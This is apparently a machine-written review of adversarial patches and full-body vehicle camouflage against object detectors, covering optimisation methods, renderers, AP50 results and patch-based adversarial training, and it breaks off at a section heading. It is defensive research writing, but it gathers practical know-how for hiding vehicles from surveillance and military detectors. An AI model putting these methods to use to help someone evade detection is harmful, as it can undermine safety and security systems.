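# Does adversarial training on flat patches protect vehicle detectors against full-body camouflage?

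## Vehicle detectors, printed patches and adversarial training

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that reports which objects an image contains and where they are. Detectors count cars at junctions, warn driverless vehicles of pedestrians and search drone footage for trucks and aircraft. Since the late 2010s researchers have known that a printed colour pattern, computed for the purpose, can make a detector overlook the object that carries it. An adversarial patch is a small, flat pattern of this kind that covers part of an object or scene. Full-body camouflage covers most of a vehicle's painted surface with a texture optimised to work from many viewpoints.

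Adversarial training, a leading defence, generates attacks against a model while it learns and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Engineers who want to stop patches naturally train on patches. A detector trained this way will not necessarily withstand a vehicle covered in an adversarial texture, and this matters in practice.

Armed forces have an interest in both using vehicle detectors and evading them. Drones collect far more footage than analysts can watch. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, describe the likely arrangement, in which software searches the images first and a human operator confirms or rejects what it flags. A vehicle that the software misses never reaches the operator. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, call traditional camouflage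 impractical for aircraft and other large mobile equipment. More recently, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) works with 15 classes of military vehicle and tests seven of them under branches, netting and multi-spectral covers, which are ordinary camouflage rather than patterns computed to exploit a particular network.

### What a detector reports, and how to score it

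For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box around the object, a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLOv2, the detector in both of the early patch studies below, produces these by reducing the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and making five predictions in every grid cell. Each prediction contains the position and size of a box, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains any object at all) and a score for every class. The user picks a confidence threshold, and the software drops everything below it. An attacker can therefore make a vehicle vanish by pushing the score under the threshold, without making the network see something else.

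Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left scores 0.5, the lowest score that counts as correct under the AP50 measure.

Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, set out the rest of the arithmetic. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is whatever remains, one minus recall. Suppose a set of images contains four vehicles and the detector returns four boxes, one of them on a shed. The fourth vehicle gets no box at all. Ranked by confidence, the boxes give:

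| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no (shed) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the detector misses one vehicle in four, a miss rate of 25%. At a threshold of 0.7, the miss rate is 50%. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of threshold by taking the area under the precision-recall curve, using the highest precision available at each level of recall or beyond. Here, AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 69%. It is called AP50 if a box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

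If a patch on the second vehicle lowers its confidence from 0.8 to 0.05, the miss rate at a threshold of 0.4 doubles to 50%. AP falls only to 62.5%, because the correct box is still in the list of detections and only one false alarm outranks it. An AP50 of 60% therefore does not mean that the detector misses 40% of vehicles.

Small differences in AP or miss rate deserve little weight. Padilla and colleagues scored one set of 24 detections with the two common ways of drawing the curve and got APs of 26.84% and 24.56%. Miss rates should be reported with the number of images they are based on. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, a patch on the hull produced a miss rate of 18% on a small YOLO detector, or 6 of 33 images. The detector had found the boat in all 33 before the patch was added. This is a sensible way to count, but it leaves out every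 boat the detector would have missed anyway.

### Two early patches

Researchers had already fooled detectors with altered stop signs. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) tried to do the same with people, who are a harder target because, unlike stop signs, they vary in appearance. A single pattern had to work across differences in build, clothing and posture. The paper used a printed square of about 40 by 40 centimetres, which a person holds in front of the body.

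The method reverses ordinary training. Normally the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Thys and colleagues froze the weights of YOLOv2 and changed the patch. They started from random pixels, pasted the patch onto every person in a batch of photographs, ran the detector, and traced its output back to learn how each pixel of the patch should change. The quantity to minimise was

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

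where $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score left in the image, $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{nps}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Before each pasting they also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise and shifted its brightness and contrast.

On the test photographs, the patch cut recall from 100% to 26.46%. The baseline is 100% because the detector's own output on the clean images served as the answer key. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so obstruction alone explains little of the effect. The optimisation target made a large difference. A patch that lowered only the "person" score left recall at 77.58%, while one that lowered the product of both scores left it at 39.31%. In one case, lowering the product produced a patch that looked like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it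 as one. The printed patch also worked on video, as long as the person held it in roughly the right place.

Adhikari and colleagues, whose team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities, carried the method over to aircraft seen from above. They used satellite and aerial images and again attacked YOLOv2. Aerial images have no natural "up", so they rotated the patch through the full circle during optimisation, and the finished patterns came out mostly as rings. They compared five arrangements, each against a noise patch of the same size:

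| Patch (sides relative to the aircraft's box) | AP with noise patch | AP with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on top (0.2 × 0.2) | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Small, on top (0.1 × 0.1) | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Two smaller, on top (0.075 × 0.075 each) | 95.4% | 48.9% |
| Small, less colourful, on top (0.1 × 0.1) | 94.3% | 77.4% |
| Large, beside the aircraft (0.2 × 0.2) | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch covers one per cent of the box and still removes more than half of the detector's average precision (AP). The top row is harder to interpret because plain noise alone halves the AP by covering so much of the aircraft. The larger the pattern, the more a test needs a noise control. The patterns were also specialised by size. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, AP fell only to 70.3%, against 37.8% for a patch made for that size.

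All of these tests were done on digital images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) lists real-world tests and the hardening of detectors as future work. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran real-world tests with cars and a later YOLO model. In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked best, lowering average objectness by about 86%. Outdoors, a printed sheet on the roof worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility.

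### One pattern for many views

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists the steps in a physical attack: someone computes a pattern, manufactures it, and photographs it before the detector receives the image. The last two steps, which a digital attack skips, can make the attack fail. Printing shifts the colours, the camera adds noise, and the viewing angle is rarely the one the attacker planned for, so a pattern tuned to a single image usually stops working.

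The standard remedy is expectation over transformation: optimise one pattern for its average effect over many angles, sizes and lighting conditions. The random rotations and rescalings in both patch studies are a simple form of it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Their objective is

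$$\arg\max_{x'} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original pattern, $x'$ the altered one, and $t$ a random change of view drawn from a chosen collection $T$. The first term favors patterns that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label $y_t$, on average over those views. The second penalizes differences from the original, with a weight set by $\lambda$. An attacker who wants to hide an object can instead minimize the average objectness score and, if a garish pattern is acceptable, drop the second term. In practice, the computer draws a few random views at each step, averages the directions of improvement over them and adjusts the pattern.

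For a flat picture, $t$ can be a rotation, a rescaling or added noise. For a solid object, $t$ renders the object from some viewpoint with the texture wrapped round it. Athalye and colleagues observed that when the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The optimiser can therefore work back from the picture to the texture, and full-body camouflage later relied on this.

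"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests on two 3D-printed objects with adversarial patterns. In 100 photographs of a turtle from varied viewpoints, a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. The paper also notes that the wider the range of views a pattern must survive, the more it generally has to change the object.

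### What the attacker may do and know

No defence stops every attack, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) give a clear one for a car under an overhead traffic camera. The attacker wants their own car to go undetected. They may print one pattern and fix it to the roof, but they can't alter the rest of the scene or tune the pattern on the test images.

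NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit images and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. For judging a defence, the difference between transfer and adaptive attacks matters more. A transfer attack is optimised on one detector and tried on another. An adaptive attack targets the defended system itself, with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that begins after the defence has been completely specified and is limited only by the threat model.

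Transfer attacks are the more realistic threat in many settings, since an army won't publish the weights of its detector, but they are weaker and less predictable. Thys and colleagues found that their patch did not transfer well from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different architecture. Adhikari and colleagues cite later clothing patterns that did transfer well. In the boat study, miss rates were 18% and 23% with full access to the detector, and between 5% and 8% on a transformer-based detector that was not used to make the patch. The samples are too small for exact comparison, but a drop is unsurprising.

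Transfer attacks alone are a weak test of a defence, and defences that passed weak tests have often failed stronger ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three major machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had come with some attempt at an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, mostly by fitting simple, well-known tools to each defence. They found that too many of the original tests had reused an attack built to break an earlier defence.

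### Training against the worst permitted attack

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, and its usual mathematical form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct answer, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's change to the image is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model permits. The inner step is an attack that finds, for each image, the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer step is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make the average loss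 on these worst cases as low as possible. The two steps alternate many thousands of times.

If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack can fool the model, which Mądry and colleagues present as the formula's main appeal. This guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$. Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left. If that search is too weak, the model learns to withstand only weak attacks, a failure that Tramèr and colleagues found in several of the defences they broke. Even a good search gives only partial protection. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified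 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. NIST adds that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat.

In most of this work $\mathcal{S}$ is bounded global noise: the attacker may alter every pixel in the image, but each only by a tiny amount, often 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. No one can apply that to a real street. A patch is nearly the opposite, confined to a small area but free to change the pixels there as strongly as print allows. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write the patch version by adding a mask:

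$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \max_{\|\delta_p \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_p \odot M),\, y\big) \right]$$

In patch-based adversarial training, the mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones laid over the image, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the attacker's pattern $\delta_p$ appears only where the mask is one. The bound $\beta$ on how much each of those pixels may change is now large, up to the full range from black to white. The loss $L_d$ of a detector $f_\theta$ penalizes both wrong boxes and wrong classes. Everything else is as before.

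For detectors, the mask's position also has to vary. Li and colleagues allow each object's box to contain a patch and place it at random within the box, because a network that always saw the patch in the same spot could learn to infer the object's position from it. Wang and colleagues skip the inner step and fill their patches with random pixels. This takes less computation and, by their measurements, helps against roof patches, but the network never trains on worst-case patches.

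The mask makes the gap in the argument easy to locate. A texture that runs over the bonnet, doors, roof and boot needs ones across most of the vehicle, and patch-based training never permitted such a mask. The formula therefore promises nothing about full-body camouflage. It doesn't rule out a benefit either, since a network may learn something from patches that serves it more widely, and only experiments can settle how much. (Li and colleagues themselves add bounded global noise to the patches, a mixture known as composite training.)

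Patch-based training protects against full-body camouflage if the detector still finds the vehicle after an attacker has optimised a texture against that hardened detector. Good scores against patches don't show this, and neither does surviving a texture made for a different, undefended network. A fair measure of the degree of protection compares the hardened detector's AP50 or miss rate, under the most damaging texture anyone can find for it, with the same figure for an ordinary detector facing a texture made for that detector.

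## Simulator attacks that optimise a texture over the whole vehicle

Researchers can test a flat patch digitally by pasting it onto photographs, but a texture that wraps round a car is harder to test because the bonnet, doors and roof face different ways and no single photograph shows them all. They therefore design full-body camouflage in a simulator. Most use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, where they can photograph one car from any side, at any time of day and in any amount of fog, and repaint it as often as they like.

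### One texture, many cameras

In a simulator, a car is a mesh of small flat triangles. Its paint comes from a flat image, called the texture map or UV map, in which each triangle has its own place. To draw the car, a renderer finds the triangles visible to the camera and looks up their colours in the texture map. The attacker lays the drawn car over a street scene, runs the detector, and adjusts the texture map to lower the detector's scores. The attacker then moves the camera and repeats the process, adjusting the same texture map each time.

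Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, wrote this down as a single optimisation problem, and later attacks mostly follow the same plan. With the averaging over views and weather spelled out, it is

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,w}\Big[ L_{att}\big(f_\theta\big(M_c \odot R(G,T;c,w) + (1-M_c)\odot B_{c,w}\big)\big)\Big] + \mu\, L_{smooth}$$

Here $T$ is the texture map, $G$ the mesh, $R$ the renderer, $c$ the camera position, $w$ the weather and light, and $B_{c,w}$ the street scene. The mask $M_c$ is the car's outline seen from $c$. The attack loss $L_{att}$ is high when the detector $f_\theta$ detects the car, and $L_{smooth}$, with weight $\mu$, is a smoothness penalty like the one in the patch attacks. The detector's weights $\theta$ again stay fixed.

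To improve the texture, the optimiser needs a gradient, the list of how much the loss would change with each texture pixel $t$. In a single view, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{att}}{\partial t} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial L_{att}}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels of the finished picture. Any neural detector can supply the first factor. The second needs a differentiable renderer, which reports how each pixel of the picture would change if the texture changed. Much of the history of these attacks is a search for a renderer that reports this and also draws a believable car.

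For a flat patch, $R$ does little more than rotate, rescale and paste the pattern, and the whole pattern is usually visible in every picture. On a car, a camera on the right contributes nothing to the gradient for the left-hand doors. The texture has to defeat the detector from each side separately, and where two views share part of the bonnet, their gradients may conflict. However, the attacker has far more surface to use. Wang and colleagues cover everything except glass, tyres and lights.

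Some recent camouflage attacks don't use a mesh. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) repaints vehicles in existing photographs and lists the missing geometry, materials and viewpoints among its limitations.

### From a stand-in network to full coverage

Unreal Engine renders convincing images but does not provide gradients for optimising a texture. CAMOU, a 2019 attack, was the first to design car camouflage in a three-dimensional simulator. *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how CAMOU trains a second neural network to imitate the whole process, from painting the car to the detector's response. The attacker then uses that network's gradients to optimise the camouflage. Another method, ER, uses a genetic algorithm, which does not need gradients. Both methods produce a small square pattern and repeat it over the bodywork.

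Neither CAMOU nor ER worked very well when Suryanto and colleagues tested them in CARLA against two detectors. On EfficientDet-D0, AP50 was 98% for the ordinary car, 62% for a random pattern, 53% for CAMOU and 46% for ER. On YOLOv4, the figures were 99%, 89%, 81% and 77%. Most of CAMOU's effect on EfficientDet-D0 came simply from painting the car in odd colours, so these tests need a random pattern as a control, just as patch tests need a noise patch.

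The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) replaced the stand-in with a renderer that calculates approximate gradients directly. Wang and colleagues optimised the attack against YOLOv3 on 12,500 CARLA images, then tested it against four other detectors on 3,000 more. They report the percentage of correct detections at an overlap of 0.5, a simpler measure than AP50. That percentage fell from 92.1% to 32.1% on YOLOv5 and from 86.0% to 34.0% on Faster R-CNN.

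The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much coverage matters. An earlier attack, DAS, painted only the roof, bonnet and doors, and left Faster R-CNN at 62.1%. When Wang and colleagues extended DAS to the whole body, the figure dropped to 51.4%. FCA's own loss lowered it further to 34.0%, so the choice of what to optimise made more difference than the extra area.

The attack can target the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the objectness score, and the probability of the class "car". Thys and colleagues had found objectness the best target for hiding people, but Wang and colleagues found it the worst of the three for cars. A texture that lowered only objectness succeeded on 46.2% of the cars YOLOv5 had previously detected, compared with 82.8% for one that lowered only the class probability. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because Wang and colleagues count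 a car labelled as something else as a success. That isn't obviously a success against a driverless vehicle, which still has to brake for the object.

Viewpoint and distance made less difference than one might expect. Wang and colleagues rendered 4,320 pictures of the car on a plain background, from six distances, six camera heights and every three degrees around it. The attack's success rate against YOLOv5 was at least 68.6% in every combination of distance and 45-degree sector. However, a plain background makes the test easier for the attack, because the texture doesn't have to compete with a street scene.

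### Light, shadow and more than one car

FCA's renderer lights the car separately and pastes it onto a finished background, so shadows don't fall across the bodywork and the sky doesn't reflect in it. DTA, the Differentiable Transformation Attack, addressed this by training a network to repaint cars the way Unreal Engine would render them.

To train their network, Suryanto and colleagues placed a Toyota Camry at 75 spots on a CARLA map, photographed it from eight sides, and repainted it in 50 flat colours. The network takes a picture of the car in one colour and predicts how it would look in another. It extracts maps of light and shade from the picture and applies them to the new colour by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Flat colours have no pattern to misplace, so the network learns only the lighting. Once trained, it provides the gradients that the simulator lacks.

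DTA was optimised against two detectors, EfficientDet-D0 and YOLOv4. It lowered AP50 to 34% on EfficientDet-D0, well below the scores for CAMOU and ER, but only to 76% on YOLOv4, one point better than the genetic algorithm. The texture made for EfficientDet-D0 also worked against other detectors and on a different car. On an Audi TT, it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 94% to 41%, while a random pattern lowered it to 69%.

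DTA handles geometry poorly because it projects a repeated 16-by-16-pixel pattern onto the car as if most of the body were flat. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern from three directions and uses the orientation of the surface at each point to decide how to apply the projections. The method needs only depth information, not a texture map for each model of car, so one pattern can go on any vehicle and the optimiser can improve it on several at once. Suryanto and colleagues optimised the pattern on five cars and held five others back.

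ACTIVE also changed the loss. FCA lowers the score for "car", which can leave the detector reporting another object, such as a cake or a boat, in the same place. For every box that overlaps the vehicle by more than half, ACTIVE multiplies the objectness by the highest class score, then minimises the largest product. Against YOLOv3, the detector under attack, AP50 fell from 90.7% to 19.5%. On the held-out cars it fell from 86.0% to 22.6%, so the pattern lost little of its effect on new vehicles. It also worked on trucks and buses.

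Transfer to other detectors was less consistent. YOLOv7 dropped from 92.5% to 41.6%, and a transformer-based detector called PVT only from 88.6% to 51.5%. Deformable DETR, another transformer-based model, fell to 14.7%, but a random pattern alone lowered it to 47.8%, because some detectors do poorly on strangely painted cars even when the pattern isn't optimised.

Suryanto and colleagues then removed the improvements one at a time. Better mapping and random changes in size and brightness lowered AP50 from 60.5% to 24.7%, even with DTA's old loss. Switching to the new loss lowered it by only two more points.

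### Weather and a closer fit

In ACTIVE, the program that optimised the pattern and the game engine that finally applied it still placed it on the car slightly differently. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) went back to a texture map, in which each pixel belongs to a fixed spot on the body, and added a network that learns the lighting from a picture of a white car in the same scene.

They also varied the weather, combining four sun heights with four fog densities to make 16 conditions. In each condition, they photographed the car at 20 places from 128 viewpoints (eight directions, four elevation angles from 0 to 67.5 degrees, and four distances from 5 to 20 metres). This produced 40,960 images across all conditions. YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 70% to 30.4%, compared with 43.9% for ACTIVE in the same test.

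Zhou and colleagues tried both renderers with both sets of images, which separates the two improvements. The figures are AP50 on YOLOv3:

| Images used to make the texture | FCA's type of renderer | RAUCA's renderer |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 60% | 42% |
| Sixteen kinds of weather | 64% | 30% |

With the old renderer, optimising the texture under more kinds of weather made the attack slightly weaker. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the car, rendered without fog, looked increasingly out of place on a foggy street, and that the texture adapted to these impossible images. The better renderer strengthened the attack by 18 points with one kind of weather and by 34 points with sixteen. Replacing RAUCA's loss with FCA's changed the result by less than three points. These comparisons are some of the cleanest evidence available on what makes such attacks strong, because the car, the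 detector and the test images all stay the same.

In an extended version published later that year, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier method left many points of the texture map without a gradient, so those points were never optimised. They fixed this, randomised the camera positions, and gave the simulated car the matte surface of a printed sticker instead of glossy paint. In 16 weather conditions not used during optimisation, the new texture reduced AP50 on YOLOv3 from 59.1% to 1.2%. Averaged over six detectors, five of which were not used to make the texture, AP50 fell from 72.9% to 8.4%.

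### When views disagree

By 2025 the renderers were good enough that researchers turned to the optimisation itself. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, identified two faults in it.

One problem arises when the car is far from the camera. It then fills fewer pixels, so the renderer samples fewer points of its texture, and the points in between get no gradient. As a result, the texture improves only in scattered dots. The remedy is to give each skipped point the gradient of the nearest sampled point, provided that point lies within a set radius.

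The other fault is disagreement between cameras. Suppose a texture has only two pixels, and that one view wants to change them by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0.5), which does nothing for the first view. Liang and colleagues sort the views so that the one where the attack is doing worst comes first, and then remove from each later gradient $g_i$ whatever part of it repeats or opposes the earlier ones:

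$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\; g_j^{\perp}$$

In the example, the second change becomes (0, 1) and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5). Applying this average improves the result for the first view and, if the step is small, doesn't worsen it for the second.

YOLOv3 detected an ordinary car with an AP50 of 90.2%. The basic attack, without either remedy, lowered this to 11.8%. Settling the disagreements alone lowered it to 8.6%, copying gradients alone to 3.5%, and the two together to 2.2%. AP50 stayed low at distances from 5 to 15 metres (2.5% on average) and at noon, at sunset, at night, in fog and in rain (2.9%).

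Camera height mattered more. At ground level AP50 was still 12.5%, but from 15 degrees upwards it was zero. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which carry no camouflage and are a strong clue that a car is present, but can't be seen from above. However, an ordinary car seen from 60 degrees scored only 45.3%, so part of the camouflage's apparent success at steep angles is due to the detector's unfamiliarity with views from above. This limits what can be concluded from these tests about detection from drones.

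### Camouflage from image generators, and a truck

Three more attacks from 2024 changed either the source of the pattern or the target. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents FPA, which produces the texture with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. Its renderer can place lamps in the scene and vary how strongly the surface reflects their light. A version made with only 20 background pictures, none containing a car, lowered YOLOv3's score from 89.8% to 14.6%.

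FPA also found that a texture optimised against YOLOv5 hurt YOLOv3 more than one optimised against YOLOv3 itself, leaving it with an AP50 of 15.9% rather than 21.2%. Optimising with full access to YOLOv3 therefore did not produce the strongest attack on it. A white-box score is an upper limit on a detector's worst-case performance, which may be lower.

Most of these textures look like spilled paint, and a person would notice them at once. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker describe the camouflage in words. A pre-trained image generator takes the description and a hidden set of numbers, and the optimiser adjusts only those numbers. A cap on their size keeps the image close to the description. With the prompt "colorful camouflage", YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 71.2% to 48.5%, about the same as with ACTIVE. Prompts describing natural objects were slightly less effective than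 abstract ones.

Nearly all of this work concerns cars, often the same Audi E-Tron. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) instead rendered a truck in the newer Unreal Engine 5 and attacked YOLOv8. They render the truck once in plain grey to capture its shadows and highlights without any pattern, and a network uses this image to light the adversarial texture. YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so the attack lowers the scores of all 80 classes for every box that lies mostly inside the truck's own box, however small. A loss based on ordinary overlap would miss a tight box round one door, because that box overlaps little with the truck as a whole. On unseen test images AP50 was 0.99%, and the pattern also transferred to Faster R-CNN and older YOLO models.

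The next table gives the detector's AP50 from each attack's own tests, first for the detector the attack was made for and then for Faster R-CNN, which was not used to make the attack. The figure for an ordinary vehicle comes first in each pair.

| Attack | Made for | Result there | Result on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | EfficientDet-D0 | 98% → 34% | 94% → 41% (different car) |
| ACTIVE | YOLOv3 | 90.7% → 19.5% | 87.8% → 41.7% |
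| RAUCA | YOLOv3 | 70.0% → 30.4% | 76.1% → 40.6% |
| RAUCA, extended | YOLOv3 | 59.1% → 1.2% | 77.4% → 6.8% |
| CNCA | YOLOv3 | 71.2% → 48.5% | 77.1% → 50.4% |
| FPA | YOLOv5 | 97.9% → 8.8% | 83.9% → 31.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 90.2% → 2.2% | 95.7% → 14.6% |

Every texture is less effective against the unfamiliar detector, but the better ones still impair detection. The table is not a reliable ranking of the textures, because the test scenes differ widely in difficulty. The ordinary car alone ranges from 59% to 91% on YOLOv3.

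### The same texture from 26% to 92%

FCA published its texture, and later researchers have used it as a yardstick ever since. That makes it possible to follow one pattern, on one model of car, against one detector, through a series of different tests. All the figures are AP50 on YOLOv3:

| Test | Ordinary car | Random pattern | FCA's texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPA, with FCA's type of renderer | 89.8% | 67.2% | 26.5% |
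| RAUCA, extended, sticker surface | 59.1% | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| ACTIVE, with FCA's own renderer | not given | not given | 52.1% |
| Liang and colleagues, CARLA | 90.2% | not given | 52.6% |
| RAUCA, car-paint surface | 70.0% | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| CNCA, CARLA | 71.2% | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| ACTIVE, Unreal Engine 4 | 99.6% | not given | 92.3% |

The two ACTIVE rows are the most informative. Suryanto and colleagues used the same town and car but changed the rendering. In FCA's own pipeline, the texture roughly halved the detector's performance. In Unreal Engine 4, with proper reflections, it had almost no effect because glare on the metallic paint covered most of the pattern. In a broader ACTIVE test with more camera positions, the detector scored 76.9% against FCA's texture and 70.0% against a random pattern, so the random pattern was the more effective attack.

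ACTIVE's own texture lost much less of its effect in the move. Its figure rose from 1.3% to 7.3%, and DTA's rose from 16.9% to 42.0%. Methods that modelled light and shape more faithfully kept more of their effect.

Surface finish probably explains much of the gap between the two RAUCA tests, since a matt sticker reflects less than car paint, although Zhou and colleagues also changed the sun angles and camera positions. Results also depend on the mix of camera heights. Liang and colleagues found that with FCA's texture, AP50 was 93.4% from ground level and 3.3% from 60 degrees. The average of 52.6% is far from both figures, and a few more high cameras would have lowered it and made the attack look much stronger.

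Even the ranking of the attacks can change, because each does best in the kind of setup it was designed for. ACTIVE comfortably beats FCA in the tests by Suryanto, Zhou, Lyu, Liang and their colleagues, but FCA wins by 26.5% to 49.7% in FPA's comparison. For that comparison, Li and colleagues rendered FCA's texture with the kind of renderer it was made for, but projected ACTIVE's onto the car with a simpler method that repeats the texture.

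*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) argues that a renderer's ability to reproduce real scenes largely limits what an attack can achieve, so it moves several older attacks onto one renderer before comparing them. RAUCA's two-by-two experiment supports that view, although Liang and colleagues gained a further 9.6 points from the optimisation alone.

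### Detectors without a defence

These experiments use standard public detectors trained on ordinary photographs, mostly from the COCO dataset. Full-body camouflage clearly works against them in simulation. The best attacks reduce AP50 to a few per cent over a full circle of viewpoints and in varied weather, and they also greatly reduce the accuracy of detectors they were never tuned on. Several of the same teams also printed their textures for scale models, where the effect was stronger than in simulation in some papers and weaker in others.

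None of the detectors had any adversarial training. Suryanto and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy in the DTA paper, and Zhou and colleagues recommend training on RAUCA's own camouflage, but neither paper reports results for it. Transfer between undefended detectors can't replace a test on a patch-trained one. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN differ in design but learned from similar photographs, whereas a patch-trained detector has learned from attacked photographs and may rely on different features of a car.

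The simulator studies supply half of the comparison needed to test protection by showing how an ordinary detector performs against a texture optimised against it. They also show how easily the other half, a test of a patch-trained detector, could mislead. If a patch-trained detector scored 92% on FCA's texture rendered in Unreal Engine 4, the defence would look excellent, but undefended YOLOv3 gets the same score. A sound test would first confirm that its renderer and cameras can produce a texture that defeats an ordinary detector, and then repeat the whole optimisation against the patch-trained one.

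## Controlled tests of patch-trained detectors against full-surface textures

The closest published experiment to the missing vehicle test uses clothes instead of cars. In PBCAT, the source of the formula for patch-based adversarial training, Li and colleagues trained the same detector in several ways, including one version trained only on patches. They attacked each version with patterns that cover most of a person's clothing, optimised afresh against that version with full access to its weights.

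### Clothing that hides its wearer

The printed square of Thys and colleagues works only while it faces the camera. AdvTexture, which Hu, Huang and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the square with a pattern that repeats across the cloth, so some of it is visible from any side. AdvCaT (2023) makes the cloth look like ordinary camouflage. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which reuses AdvCaT, describes the pattern as polygons in a few base colours, whose layout depends on adjustable control points. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University is an author of AdvTexture, AdvCaT and PBCAT, so the team testing the PBCAT defence included an author of both attacks.

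Like full-body camouflage, these textures cover most of the visible surface and have to work from many viewing angles. Li and colleagues put them on a computer-generated person rendered into photographs of different scenes, with 376 backgrounds for optimising the textures and another 130 for the test. For the printed patch, they used Inria, a standard set of pedestrian photographs. The main detector was Faster R-CNN, trained on all 80 object categories in COCO.

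AdvTexture clothing lowers an ordinary Faster R-CNN's AP50 on the rendered people from 86.4% to 0.2%, and AdvCaT clothing lowers it to 0.3%. The printed patch has a weaker effect, lowering AP50 on Inria from 96.2% to 37.3%.

### How PBCAT builds its training images

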